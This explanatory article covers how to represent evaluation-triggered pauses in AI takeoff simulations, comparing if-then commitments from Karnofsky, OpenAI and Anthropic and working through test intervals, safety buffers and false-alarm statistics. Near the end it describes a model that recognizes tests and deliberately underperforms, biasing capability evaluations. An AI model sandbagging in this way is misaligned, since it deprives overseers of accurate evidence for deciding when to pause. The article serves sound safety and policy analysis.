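# Modeling evaluation-triggered pauses in simulations of AI takeoff

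## What an evaluation-triggered pause is and how a takeoff simulation works

An evaluation-triggered pause is a halt in training or deploying AI models that begins when a test shows a dangerous capability and ends once adequate safeguards are in place. Several AI companies have promised such pauses, and some policy proposals would require them. A pause's effect depends on when it starts, how long it lasts and how fast AI is improving at the time. Nobody can test a pause on the real industry first, so researchers use simulations of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from speeding up AI research to exceeding top human experts at nearly all cognitive work.

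The promise behind such a pause is an if-then commitment. In the general form given in Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. The primer's main example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing earlier, when the warning signs appear.

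The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the commitment requires action. In this example, it is the ability to coach an amateur all the way to a working weapon. Developers can't test for this directly, because a full test would end with somebody releasing a weapon. Instead they run capability evaluations, which are tests on safer and usually easier tasks. An evaluator might show the model a photo of a half-finished laboratory procedure and ask what has gone wrong. Suppose the developer decides to stop training any model that answers half of these questions as well as an expert. That score is the trigger, the condition that starts the pause. Because the questions are easier than the real task, a model should reach the trigger while its ability is still some way below the threshold. This gap is the safety buffer. The pause then lasts until the resumption condition is met. Here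 that might mean that an outside team has tried hard to extract weapons advice from the model and failed, and that the model's weights are secure enough.

### The loop

A takeoff simulation moves forward in short steps of time, and feedback does most of the work. Research compute and the current ability of AI set the speed of progress. Progress raises ability, and more able AI does research faster, so the next step starts from a higher speed. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, fits the whole loop on one line:

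dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε

The left side is the gain in capability per month. On the right:

- F is capability, an index that runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end.
- K is the lab's compute: its specialized chips, with the data centers and electricity that run them.
- x is the share of that compute that goes to capability research. The rest serves customers or goes to safety research.
- ε is the response of research speed to research compute. If ε is one half, a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.
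- φ(F) is the productivity of research when a model of capability F helps to do it. This term closes the loop, because F appears on both sides.

Most working simulations are far more complex than Gan's line, which needs about five parameters. The AI Futures Model, described in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), treats the automation of coding separately from the automation of "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, counts 33 parameters in that model and presents a simpler alternative with 8.

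Unlike the AI Futures Model, Gan's scenario does not allow a takeoff to fizzle. In the AI Futures Model, if new ideas become harder to find faster than AI's research taste improves, the acceleration fades until more compute arrives. In Gan's scenario, φ rises with F by assumption and compute grows on a fixed schedule, so the acceleration always comes. This simplification seems acceptable for studying pauses. A pause acts on x, and the short equation makes it easy to follow how F changes when x changes. In a model with 33 parameters, it is much harder to tell whether a result comes from the pause rule or from something else.

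### An 18-month scenario

Gan sets F = 0 at the Automated Coder, the point at which AI fully automates software engineering, and F = 1 at AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He assumes that going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed, meaning with a lab's usual division of compute and no regulation. Compute doubles every six months, so the lab ends with eight times its starting amount. Half of the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The exponent ε is one half. Research productivity is φ(F) = θ × 10^F, so the same compute makes research ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0. The constant θ is chosen to make the full-speed run last 18 months.

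With these choices, capability rises slowly at first and very steeply at the end. In the first month F rises by a little over 0.01. Compute is then 12 percent larger and research about 3 percent more productive for the same compute, so the next month starts about 9 percent faster, and the speedup continues to compound. Capability reaches roughly 0.10 after six months and 0.29 after a year. It passes the halfway mark at month 15.1 and covers the upper half of the scale in the last three months. By the end, research is running 28 times as fast as at the start. Recursive improvement contributes a factor of 10 and compute a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight.

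This scenario is not a forecast. The 1.5-year figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy ideas the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The forecasting group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and offers the figure "for the sake of example". In the same example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in irreversible AI takeover. Gan also says that the scenario's magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. The six-month doubling has the best support, since the compute used to train machine-learning models has grown at about that rate since the early 2010s, though a lab's total stock of chips may not grow as fast. The tenfold speedup and the exponent are illustrative.

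The length of the takeoff matters most for pauses, and it is very uncertain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for this same stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months and 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years. An 18-month takeoff is therefore at the slow end of the medians but much faster than the 90th percentiles. As a check, Gan reruns the main results with a 36-month takeoff.

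Only the two ends of the index are defined. F = 0.5 doesn't correspond to any benchmark score or particular dangerous skill, so a modeler who sets a trigger there is assuming that some real test could identify that point.

### Two ways to pause the loop

Pausing sets x to zero in the equation. Capability research stops, so dF/dt falls to zero and F stays constant while K keeps growing. A pause that a regulator could enforce would be less complete. One version in the AI Futures Project proposal makes companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The group expects that companies might still generate training data early for later use, and that their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

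The modeler still has to decide what sets x to zero. The easy option is to fix the dates in advance, for example by stopping at month 15 and starting again at month 18. The alternative is a state-dependent rule, which is based on the current values of the simulated variables. Such a rule might set x to zero when F reaches 0.5, whatever the month.

If there is only one run and the modeler knows its path, the choice makes no difference. In the 18-month scenario "stop at month 15.1" and "stop at F = 0.5" describe the same pause. The two come apart once the speed of takeoff is uncertain, because then there are many runs and a date means something different in each. Gan's formula for the full-speed path gives these values for the 18-month takeoff and its 36-month variant:

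| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Capability when a pause dated month 15 begins | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Month in which a pause triggered at F = 0.5 begins | 15.1 | 31.9 |

The dated pause starts when the fast run is almost exactly halfway up and the slow run has barely progressed beyond the Automated Coder. If the dangerous capabilities lie around F = 0.5, the slow run pauses on models that did not need it, then goes through the dangerous region about a year and a half later with no pause. In a nine-month takeoff the dated pause never happens, because the takeoff ends six months before the pause is due. Under the state-dependent rule the two runs pause almost 17 months apart but at the same capability. An if-then commitment is a promise to pause at a given capability, so a simulation of one should work this way.

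Compute doubles every six months in both runs, so the slow run has about seven times as much compute when it reaches F = 0.5 as the fast run had at the same capability. A lab's compute partly determines what it can do on the day a pause ends.

Adding the rule to the loop takes one extra line. At each time step, the simulation does the following:

1. Update compute K.
2. Check the rule. If F has reached the trigger and the resumption condition does not hold, set x to zero. Otherwise leave x at its usual half.
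3. Work out dF/dt from the equation and add the gain to F.
4. Update whatever the resumption condition depends on, and go to the next step.

In step 2, a rule that depends only on F will start a pause and never end it, because F does not change during the pause. The resumption condition has to depend on something that keeps changing while capability does not, such as the number of months since the pause began or the stock of safety knowledge (the accumulated results of safety research), which in Gan's model lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe. If the condition uses elapsed months, the modeler sets the length of the pause and the simulation determines only its starting date, whereas if it uses safety knowledge, the simulation determines both.

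The length of the time step also affects how far capability can overshoot the trigger. In the 18-month run, capability rises through the last quarter of the scale in the final month, so a simulation that checks the pause rule once a month can overshoot a late trigger by nearly a quarter of the scale. A developer who tests once a month can overshoot by the same amount.

Starting a pause on a fixed date has some advantages. The pause doesn't depend on a test that could be wrong, and everyone knows in advance when it will come. Fixed dates also make it easy to compare policies in one scenario, which is presumably why Gan's simulated pauses last 12 months and start at set times, one at month 1.5 and another at month 10. The state-dependent rule in that paper instead caps the monthly chance of catastrophe, slowing development whenever the chance would otherwise exceed the cap. A rule like this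 can use the exact values of F and risk in the simulation, whereas a real developer has only a test score to go on.

### How earlier models treated deliberate pauses

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the best-known earlier takeoff simulation, did not include a pause. The foundation Open Philanthropy published it in 2023. It defines takeoff differently, as the period from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) to AI that could automate all of them. The model centers on compute. At each time step, it multiplies the quality of AI software, the computing power a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The product determines how many tasks AI can automate, and automation then speeds up the growth of all three. Over 10,000 runs with different assumptions, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, but a tenth of them finished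 within 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. With a spread that wide, a pause on a fixed date would fall at very different stages of takeoff in different runs.

Davidson's model includes a state-dependent rule that speeds up investment growth once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, when the simulated world "wakes up" to the technology's potential. The model has no matching rule for slowing down. Davidson instead treats deliberate caution as a caveat to the results. Davidson's personal probabilities make no adjustment for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months, and the prediction that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within a year holds "unless we purposefully slow down".

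Headline forecasts still leave deliberate slowdowns out of the model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Separate exercises have begun to model the slowdown itself. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) took the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and made the simulated company wait after training each new frontier model before using it for its own research. The simulation determines when each wait starts, since that depends on when the company finishes a model. But the length of the wait is fixed and the simulation produces no test results, so the company waits 60 days whether the new model is harmless or dangerous.

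## Turning written if-then commitments into a rule a simulation can run

A company's safety framework runs to about twenty pages, mostly on reports, committees and safeguards, while the pause rule in a simulation loop is a single line. To write that line, a modeler needs six things: what the developer measures, the threshold, how often it tests, what stops (training, internal use or release), what allows it to start again, and who can override the rule. If the framework omits any of these, the modeler has to make up a value, and some of these values matter a great deal.

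### Karnofsky's tripwire

The easiest text to code is the worked example in Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, which gives rough numbers for its threshold, or "tripwire." Karnofsky had helped develop if-then commitments the year before, and wrote the example without the commercial and legal aims that can shape a company's policy. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious amateur a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing the weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise.

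Those numbers describe an experiment in which a developer recruits people who fit the description, gives some of them the model and the rest only search engines and textbooks, and counts how many succeed. The experiment could use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the term "limit evals" for the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passes one might still lack the real capability, but the developer would have no practical way to check, so it should arguably act as if the model had it. Limit evals also help developers design cheaper tests, because a model that can't do an easy task the limit eval depends on would fail the limit eval too.

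The same paper proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks and one concerns mass persuasion. The last is the ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. That last tripwire is the natural choice for a takeoff simulation, since F already stands for progress from automated coding to AI that beats the top experts. The weapons tripwires are harder to place on the F scale, because a model could become a good chemistry adviser at almost any point, including before takeoff starts.

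Karnofsky's example does not specify the interval between tests. Karnofsky also suggests that an early voluntary commitment could include an "escape clause", because a developer that keeps its promise could lose ground to one that made no promise. The clause lets the developer stop complying if such a rival is close to building a more capable model.

### What the companies have promised

By 2024 the three leading companies had each published some version of the promise, and Karnofsky's primer compares them. OpenAI would develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards, scored "high" or below on a scale that ended at "critical". Anthropic would pause training and release as needed to keep its safeguards up to standard. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the test thresholds before safeguards were ready, it would put development or release on hold "or implement additional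 protocols", such as more precise tests. With that "or", a pause was only one of the options, and a modeler would have to guess how often the company would choose it. (This is the 2024 wording. Google DeepMind has revised its framework since.)

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For self-improvement, High means the model helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only specific requirement there is tighter security, so reaching High does not pause development.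 Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognize it either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by progress fast enough, for several months, to produce a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Taken literally, the framework ends the halt once OpenAI has written a standard. Elsewhere it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, so presumably the safeguards have to work and not just exist on paper. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, says that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without a required level of assurance, a simulation has no value at which to end the pause.

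OpenAI can also loosen its rule for reasons other than test results. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but company leadership can reject its advice. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

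OpenAI was still using this framework on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its upcoming model Astra was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

Anthropic has retreated further from a fixed promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the company's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped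 the unconditional version of the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats pausing as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. So Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

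"Highly capable" here means that the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic therefore no longer promises a delay for a model that could coach an amateur through making a weapon, the example Karnofsky used to explain if-then commitments. It plans strong safeguards for such models instead. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the policy does not cover, but a modeler can't code that statement as a rule, even if it is sincere.

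A model crosses the research threshold by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the speedup. These conditions come from version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2.

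The table codes the research thresholds of both companies next to Karnofsky's weapons example.

| | Karnofsky's example (2024) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer measures | How much the model helps an amateur make a weapon | Skill at AI research, or the pace of model improvement | Ability to replace research staff, or the pace of AI progress |
| Threshold | A substantial chance of success, such as over 10% | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | All research staff replaceable at up to five times the cost, or double the earlier pace |
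| How often it tests | Blank | Before each major deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it; no interval in months | No test interval; a risk report every 3 to 6 months |
| What stops | Release and even storage of the model; in practice, development | Further development | Development and deployment, in the two competitor situations only |
| What allows resumption | Users can't extract the advice and terrorists can't easily steal the weights | OpenAI has specified safeguards to a Critical standard, which it has not yet written | A strong argument that risk is contained, a lost lead, or safeguards that match competitors' |
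| Who can override | The developer, under an optional escape clause | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case leans on rivals' risks |

Most of the blanks concern time. Neither company commits to a fixed interval between tests, and none of the three texts limits how long a decision may take. The resumption row is filled in, but it contains no quantity that a program could compare with a number. A modeler has to supply the interval, the time limit and a numerical condition for resuming.

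Even deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model was below the research threshold then in force. But it added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

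### When would the research thresholds start a pause?

Both companies define their research threshold partly by the pace of progress. The 18-month scenario gives a pace at every moment, so we can estimate when each rule would take effect. For this estimate, we treat the pace at the start of the scenario as the baseline pace in both documents and take "progress" to mean gains in F.

Research reaches double the starting pace at month 7.1, when F is only 0.12. So Anthropic's threshold comes early, and could come earlier, because an expected doubling is enough. By month 7.1, compute growth has sped up research by a factor of 1.50 and better AI by a factor of 1.33, so more than half of the doubling comes from compute. Anthropic requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a reluctant company could dispute that for a while.

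OpenAI's pace test takes much longer to trigger. Research reaches five times its starting pace at month 13.3, when F is 0.37, but it must hold that pace for "several months" before the threshold takes effect. If "several" means three, that happens at month 16.3, when F is already 0.64. If it means five, takeoff ends before the threshold takes effect.

This is a serious objection to the pace test. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator, which is a poor way to start a pause in a process that makes half its progress in the last three months. The framework partly addresses the objection. The superhuman research agent is a leading indicator, and either indicator is enough. OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. The baseline is 2024, so if research at the start of the scenario already runs at twice the 2024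 pace, three months of fivefold speed are complete by month 11.9, at an F of 0.29. The objection is therefore strongest if the leading indicator fails. OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman research-scientist agent" further, and a company that wanted to keep going could argue about the term for longer than about a measured pace.

Anthropic's pace test has a different gap. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI is making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It argues that a steady trend will probably stay steady and that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement. The clarification doesn't affect Gan's scenario, where progress always accelerates. But in a model where takeoff can fizzle, AI might do most of the research while the pace stays steady. Capability would then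 keep rising towards the same dangerous levels without the pace test ever starting a pause, and only the staff-replacement test could start one.

### A rule with four modes

A simulation can represent all of these texts with one rule that has four modes. The modeler chooses a test interval of T months and a decision lag of L months, and at each time step the simulation follows the instructions for its current mode.

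1. Running: capability research gets its usual half of the lab's compute. Every T months the developer runs quick tests. If the score reaches the trigger, switch to under review.
2. Under review: research continues while the developer runs slower and harder tests and its leadership decides what to do. After L months, go back to running if the tests have ruled out the dangerous capability. Otherwise switch to paused.
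3. Paused: capability research gets no compute. When safeguards are adequate for the current model, with a margin to spare, switch to resuming.
4. Resuming: replace the old trigger with the next one up, and give research its compute back in steps, with a test after each. Switch to running after a clean test at the full share, or back to paused if the safeguards fall short.

The split between quick and slow tests follows company practice. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset "indicative thresholds", and its advisory group can then ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. Karnofsky's limit evals would also belong in the review.

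In the second mode, the developer pauses unless the tests rule out the danger. OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had them. A modeler could instead require proof of danger before a pause, which would make pauses later and less frequent. The choice between the two rules matters most when test results contain random errors, which the next section covers.

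A stricter rule would make "paused" the default. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In the simulation, a lab would stay paused until it produced this documentation. A late or inconclusive test would therefore keep it paused, whereas a lab that runs by default would continue training.

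The fourth mode needs a new trigger because capability does not fall during a pause. If a pause begins at F = 0.5 and the trigger stays at 0.5, the first test after resumption starts another pause. OpenAI's text defines no level above Critical, and Anthropic's defines no research threshold beyond full automation, so a simulation that continues past the first pause is using thresholds that the modeler invented.

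### Why the pause needs a separate exit

The resumption condition also has to differ from the condition that starts the pause. Suppose the simulation tracks the highest capability at which current safeguards are still adequate. Call it G. The most natural rule is to pause when F rises above G and resume when G catches up. Take the 18-month scenario with F and G both at 0.5 in month 15.1, and assume that safety work raises G by 0.02 a month. (What really determines this rate is a question for the later section on when a pause should end.)

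At that point capability is rising by about 0.09 a month, more than four times as fast as G. If the simulation uses one-day steps, research runs for a day and overtakes the safeguards, stops for about four days while they catch up, then runs for another day. The output is a long series of tiny pauses that no company could carry out, since a large training run takes months.

Thermostats avoid the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Similarly, the pause rule can wait to resume research until G exceeds F by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, the pause lasts five months. Research then runs for only about 24 days before capability uses up the margin. Research moves faster than it did before the pause because compute kept growing during the pause.

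Under both rules, capability rises by an average of 0.02 a month, the pace of safety work. The margin changes the number and length of the stops but not the average speed. So a pause rule tied to safeguards acts as a speed limit if it operates for long enough, and the modeler could replace the stops with a steady slowdown by setting x between zero and the usual half.

Anthropic's policy may be moving in this direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

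Anthropic's current policy lets the promised delay end if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A simulation with a single lab has no rivals to shrink that lead, so the pause lasts until the safety argument is ready. The simulation therefore makes the promise look stronger than it is.

### Test intervals, lag and the safety buffer

So far the rule has a trigger but no safety buffer. Suppose the danger really does start at F = 0.5, the developer puts the trigger at exactly 0.5, and tests take place every three months. In the 18-month scenario the results are:

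| Month of test | Capability F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.29 | Continue |
| 15 | 0.49 | Continue |
| 18 | 1.00 | Pause |

Capability crosses the threshold two or three days after the month-15 test. The next test is at month 18, and by then takeoff is complete. The trigger has to be set lower, because the tests in this example are already perfectly accurate and better ones would not have helped.

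To find out how much lower, take the worst case, in which the model falls just short of the trigger on the day of a test. T months go by before the next test, and another L months before research stops. If capability rises at a constant speed v, it gains v × (T + L) in that time, and the safety buffer has to be at least this large:

buffer = v × (T + L)

With tests every three months, a one-month lag and a speed of 0.05 a month, the buffer is 0.05 × (3 + 1) = 0.2, so a threshold at 0.5 needs a trigger at 0.3.

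Capability doesn't grow at a constant speed during a takeoff, but for any known path, the exact trigger is the capability level T + L months before capability reaches the threshold. The buffers below are for the 18-month scenario with an assumed decision lag of one month, which is close to the 25 days between OpenAI's two announcements about Astra.

| Threshold | Buffer, monthly tests | Buffer, tests every 3 months | Buffer, tests every 6 months |
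|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| F = 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| F = 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The buffer grows down each column because capability rises further in the same few months at higher levels. With tests every three months, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the trigger only from 0.12 to 0.35. A developer that hopes to reach a high level of capability safely still has to be ready to stop quite early.

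A large buffer can stop research earlier than necessary. With the threshold at 0.5 and tests every three months, the trigger is at 0.25. If a test falls on the day capability reaches that level, research stops a month later at F = 0.30, about three months before it needed to. In the 36-month takeoff, the same trigger stops research two to five months early, depending on the day of the test. The buffer fits only one speed of takeoff, and a developer doesn't know the speed in advance.

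A developer in the middle of an acceleration will probably make the opposite mistake. Suppose it measures its speed at month 11, when capability is rising by 0.042 a month. Four months at that speed gives a buffer of 0.17 and a trigger at 0.33. In the worst case, a test in month 12.7 finds capability just below the trigger, the next test detects the crossing in month 15.7, and research stops a month later. By then F is about 0.70, which is 0.2 past the threshold, because the formula was applied to an out-of-date speed. To be safe, the developer has to use a forecast of its speed at the threshold.

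Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that multiplies the growth in computing power by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not set up the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It also could not confidently predict how much more capable a model with six times the effective compute would be. In October 2024 the company removed the sixfold figure. It also changed the schedule to every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months of improvements made after training, because the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

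Anthropic's current policy illustrates a baseline year of progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months, well over the four months needed to cover the original three-month testing interval and one-month lag. At twice the baseline rate, it takes 4.9 months, and the sixfold buffer is still just large enough. The buffer fails at about 2.4 times the baseline. At five times the baseline, the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, models use up the buffer in two months, which is less than the interval between tests. With a six-month interval, the same buffer would fail at only 1.4 times the baseline.

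Anthropic's reason for testing less often was sensible in 2024, but a takeoff requires testing more often. Its risk reports have a similar weakness. They come out every three to six months and describe models as of a date up to 30 days earlier, so just before a new report, the latest one may be seven months out of date. At the end of the 18-month scenario, the latest report could describe models with an F of 0.25. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. This helps a lot, although 30 days is a long time at the end of the scenario. Anthropic may also test more often than it reports.

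Spacing tests by progress instead of months solves part of the problem, because tests then become more frequent as research speeds up. A fourfold increase in effective compute takes 7.6 months at the baseline pace but a month and a half at five times that pace. In the simulation, the developer could test every time its own estimate of F has risen by 0.05, which is about every 16 days around F = 0.5 and every four or five days at the very end. Quick automated tests might be fast enough for this schedule, but laboratory studies with human volunteers would be too slow.

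The decision lag, however, is still measured in calendar time. With a test at every 0.05 of progress and a lag of one month, a threshold at 0.75 needs a buffer of 0.20, of which the lag accounts for 0.15. A developer could remove most of the lag by agreeing in advance to stop research on the day a score reaches the trigger and to hold the review afterward. In the four-mode rule, this only requires setting x to zero during the review as well as during the pause. But every false alarm would then halt research for a month.

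## False alarms, missed thresholds and probabilistic triggers

How often a false alarm halts research depends on how wrong the tests are, and on whether they go wrong in the same way each time. A simulation can represent both with a single line:

M = F + b + e

M is the test score, on the same scale as capability F. The bias b is an error shared by every test in a run. For example, the developer's staff may be poor at getting the model to do its best, so every score comes out too low. The noise e differs from test to test, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and might come from which questions the evaluators picked.

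The developer pauses if M is at least θ, the trigger score. (Gan's research equation uses θ for something else.) If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance that one test starts a pause is

Φ((F + b − θ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The rule contains no randomness, but the score does. So the chance of a pause rises along an S-shaped curve as true capability rises, and a fixed rule with a noisy test is already probabilistic.

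Suppose that b = 0, σ = 0.1, and the trigger and the capability threshold are both 0.5. The next section gives measured error sizes. A model with F = 0.4 is safe but has a 16 percent chance of scoring 0.5 or more, which is the false positive rate. A model with F = 0.6 is past the threshold but has a 16 percent chance of scoring below 0.5, which is the false negative rate. A model with F = 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of reaching the trigger.

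### What repetition can fix

The chance of at least one false alarm grows as developers run more tests. If ten tests each have an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The ten tests could be monthly tests of one skill or a single round of tests on ten skills.

One way to reduce false alarms is to pause only after two positives in a row. With σ = 0.1, this cuts the false positive rate at F = 0.4 from 16 percent to 2.5 percent, but it also cuts detection at F = 0.6 from 84 percent to 71 percent. Pausing when the average of the two scores exceeds 0.538 gives the same 2.5 percent false positive rate but raises detection to 81 percent. The two-in-a-row rule does worse because it treats a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 0.75.

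A second test also adds delay if the developer waits for the next test date. In the 18-month scenario, capability rises from 0.60 to 0.75 between months 16 and 17. Running both tests on the same model in the same week is much safer.

Repeating tests does not correct a bias they all share. Suppose every test understates capability by 0.2, and a model has reached F = 0.6. Its scores then center on 0.4. With the trigger at 0.5, one test detects the danger 16 percent of the time, and the average of four tests detects it 2.3 percent of the time. The average of a hundred practically never does, so more testing makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

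A developer won't know its bias, so a modeler can treat b as a random draw. If b also has a standard deviation of 0.1, no amount of averaging brings either error rate in the example under 16 percent. The false positive rate of the two-in-a-row rule rises from 2.5 to 11 percent, because a bias that causes one false alarm tends to cause the next.

A model that recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms would create this kind of bias. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses information theory to argue that if all of a model's answers pass through one strategy for handling tests, that strategy limits how much any combination of tests can reveal. The best hope is evidence whose errors have a different cause, such as the measured pace of the developer's own research.

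### Setting the trigger from the costs of error

So far the trigger has sat at the threshold, which makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. Let C_fp be the cost of a needless pause, C_fn the cost of continuing when the developer should have paused, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Continuing costs p × C_fn on average, and pausing costs (1 − p) × C_fp. So the developer should pause when

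p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Kaur sets the standard of evidence for AI evaluations in the same way, from the costs of the two errors.

Suppose a three-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the model is dangerous and achieves nothing if it is safe. Suppose also that the modeler would accept three months of delay to avoid one percentage point of risk. A needless pause then wastes 3 months. A missed pause gives up safety worth 30 months of delay but saves 3 months, for a net loss of 27. The developer should pause when the probability of danger exceeds 3/(3 + 27), or 10 percent.

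That probability can be converted into a score if we assume that the test has no bias and that the developer had no idea where F was beforehand. After a score of M, the true capability follows a normal distribution centered on M with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that it exceeds 0.5 reaches 10 percent when M is 0.37. The table repeats the calculation for other costs, and for a bias with the same standard deviation as the noise.

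| Cost of a miss, relative to a needless pause | Pause when the probability of danger exceeds | Trigger with noise only | Trigger with noise and uncertain bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 99 times | 1% | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to give their thresholds margins of safety that allow for uncertainty in estimates of risk. The formula sets the size of such a margin. This margin is added to the safety buffer for growth between tests, which already put the trigger at 0.25 in the earlier example with tests every three months. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless pause, allowing for noise lowers the trigger to 0.12. Capability reaches 0.12 around month 7 of the 18-month scenario, eight months before it reaches the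 threshold. Having to stop that early is a serious drawback of noisy tests and a good reason to pay for better ones.

A developer usually has some evidence about whether a model is dangerous before testing it, and this can matter as much as the score. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and its test has the 16 percent error rates from earlier. A positive result raises the chance to 37 percent and a negative one lowers it to 2 percent. If the developer should pause when the chance is 10 percent or higher, it can follow the test result. If the threshold is 1 percent, even a negative result leaves the chance too high to continue, and the sensible default is to stay paused until better evidence arrives.

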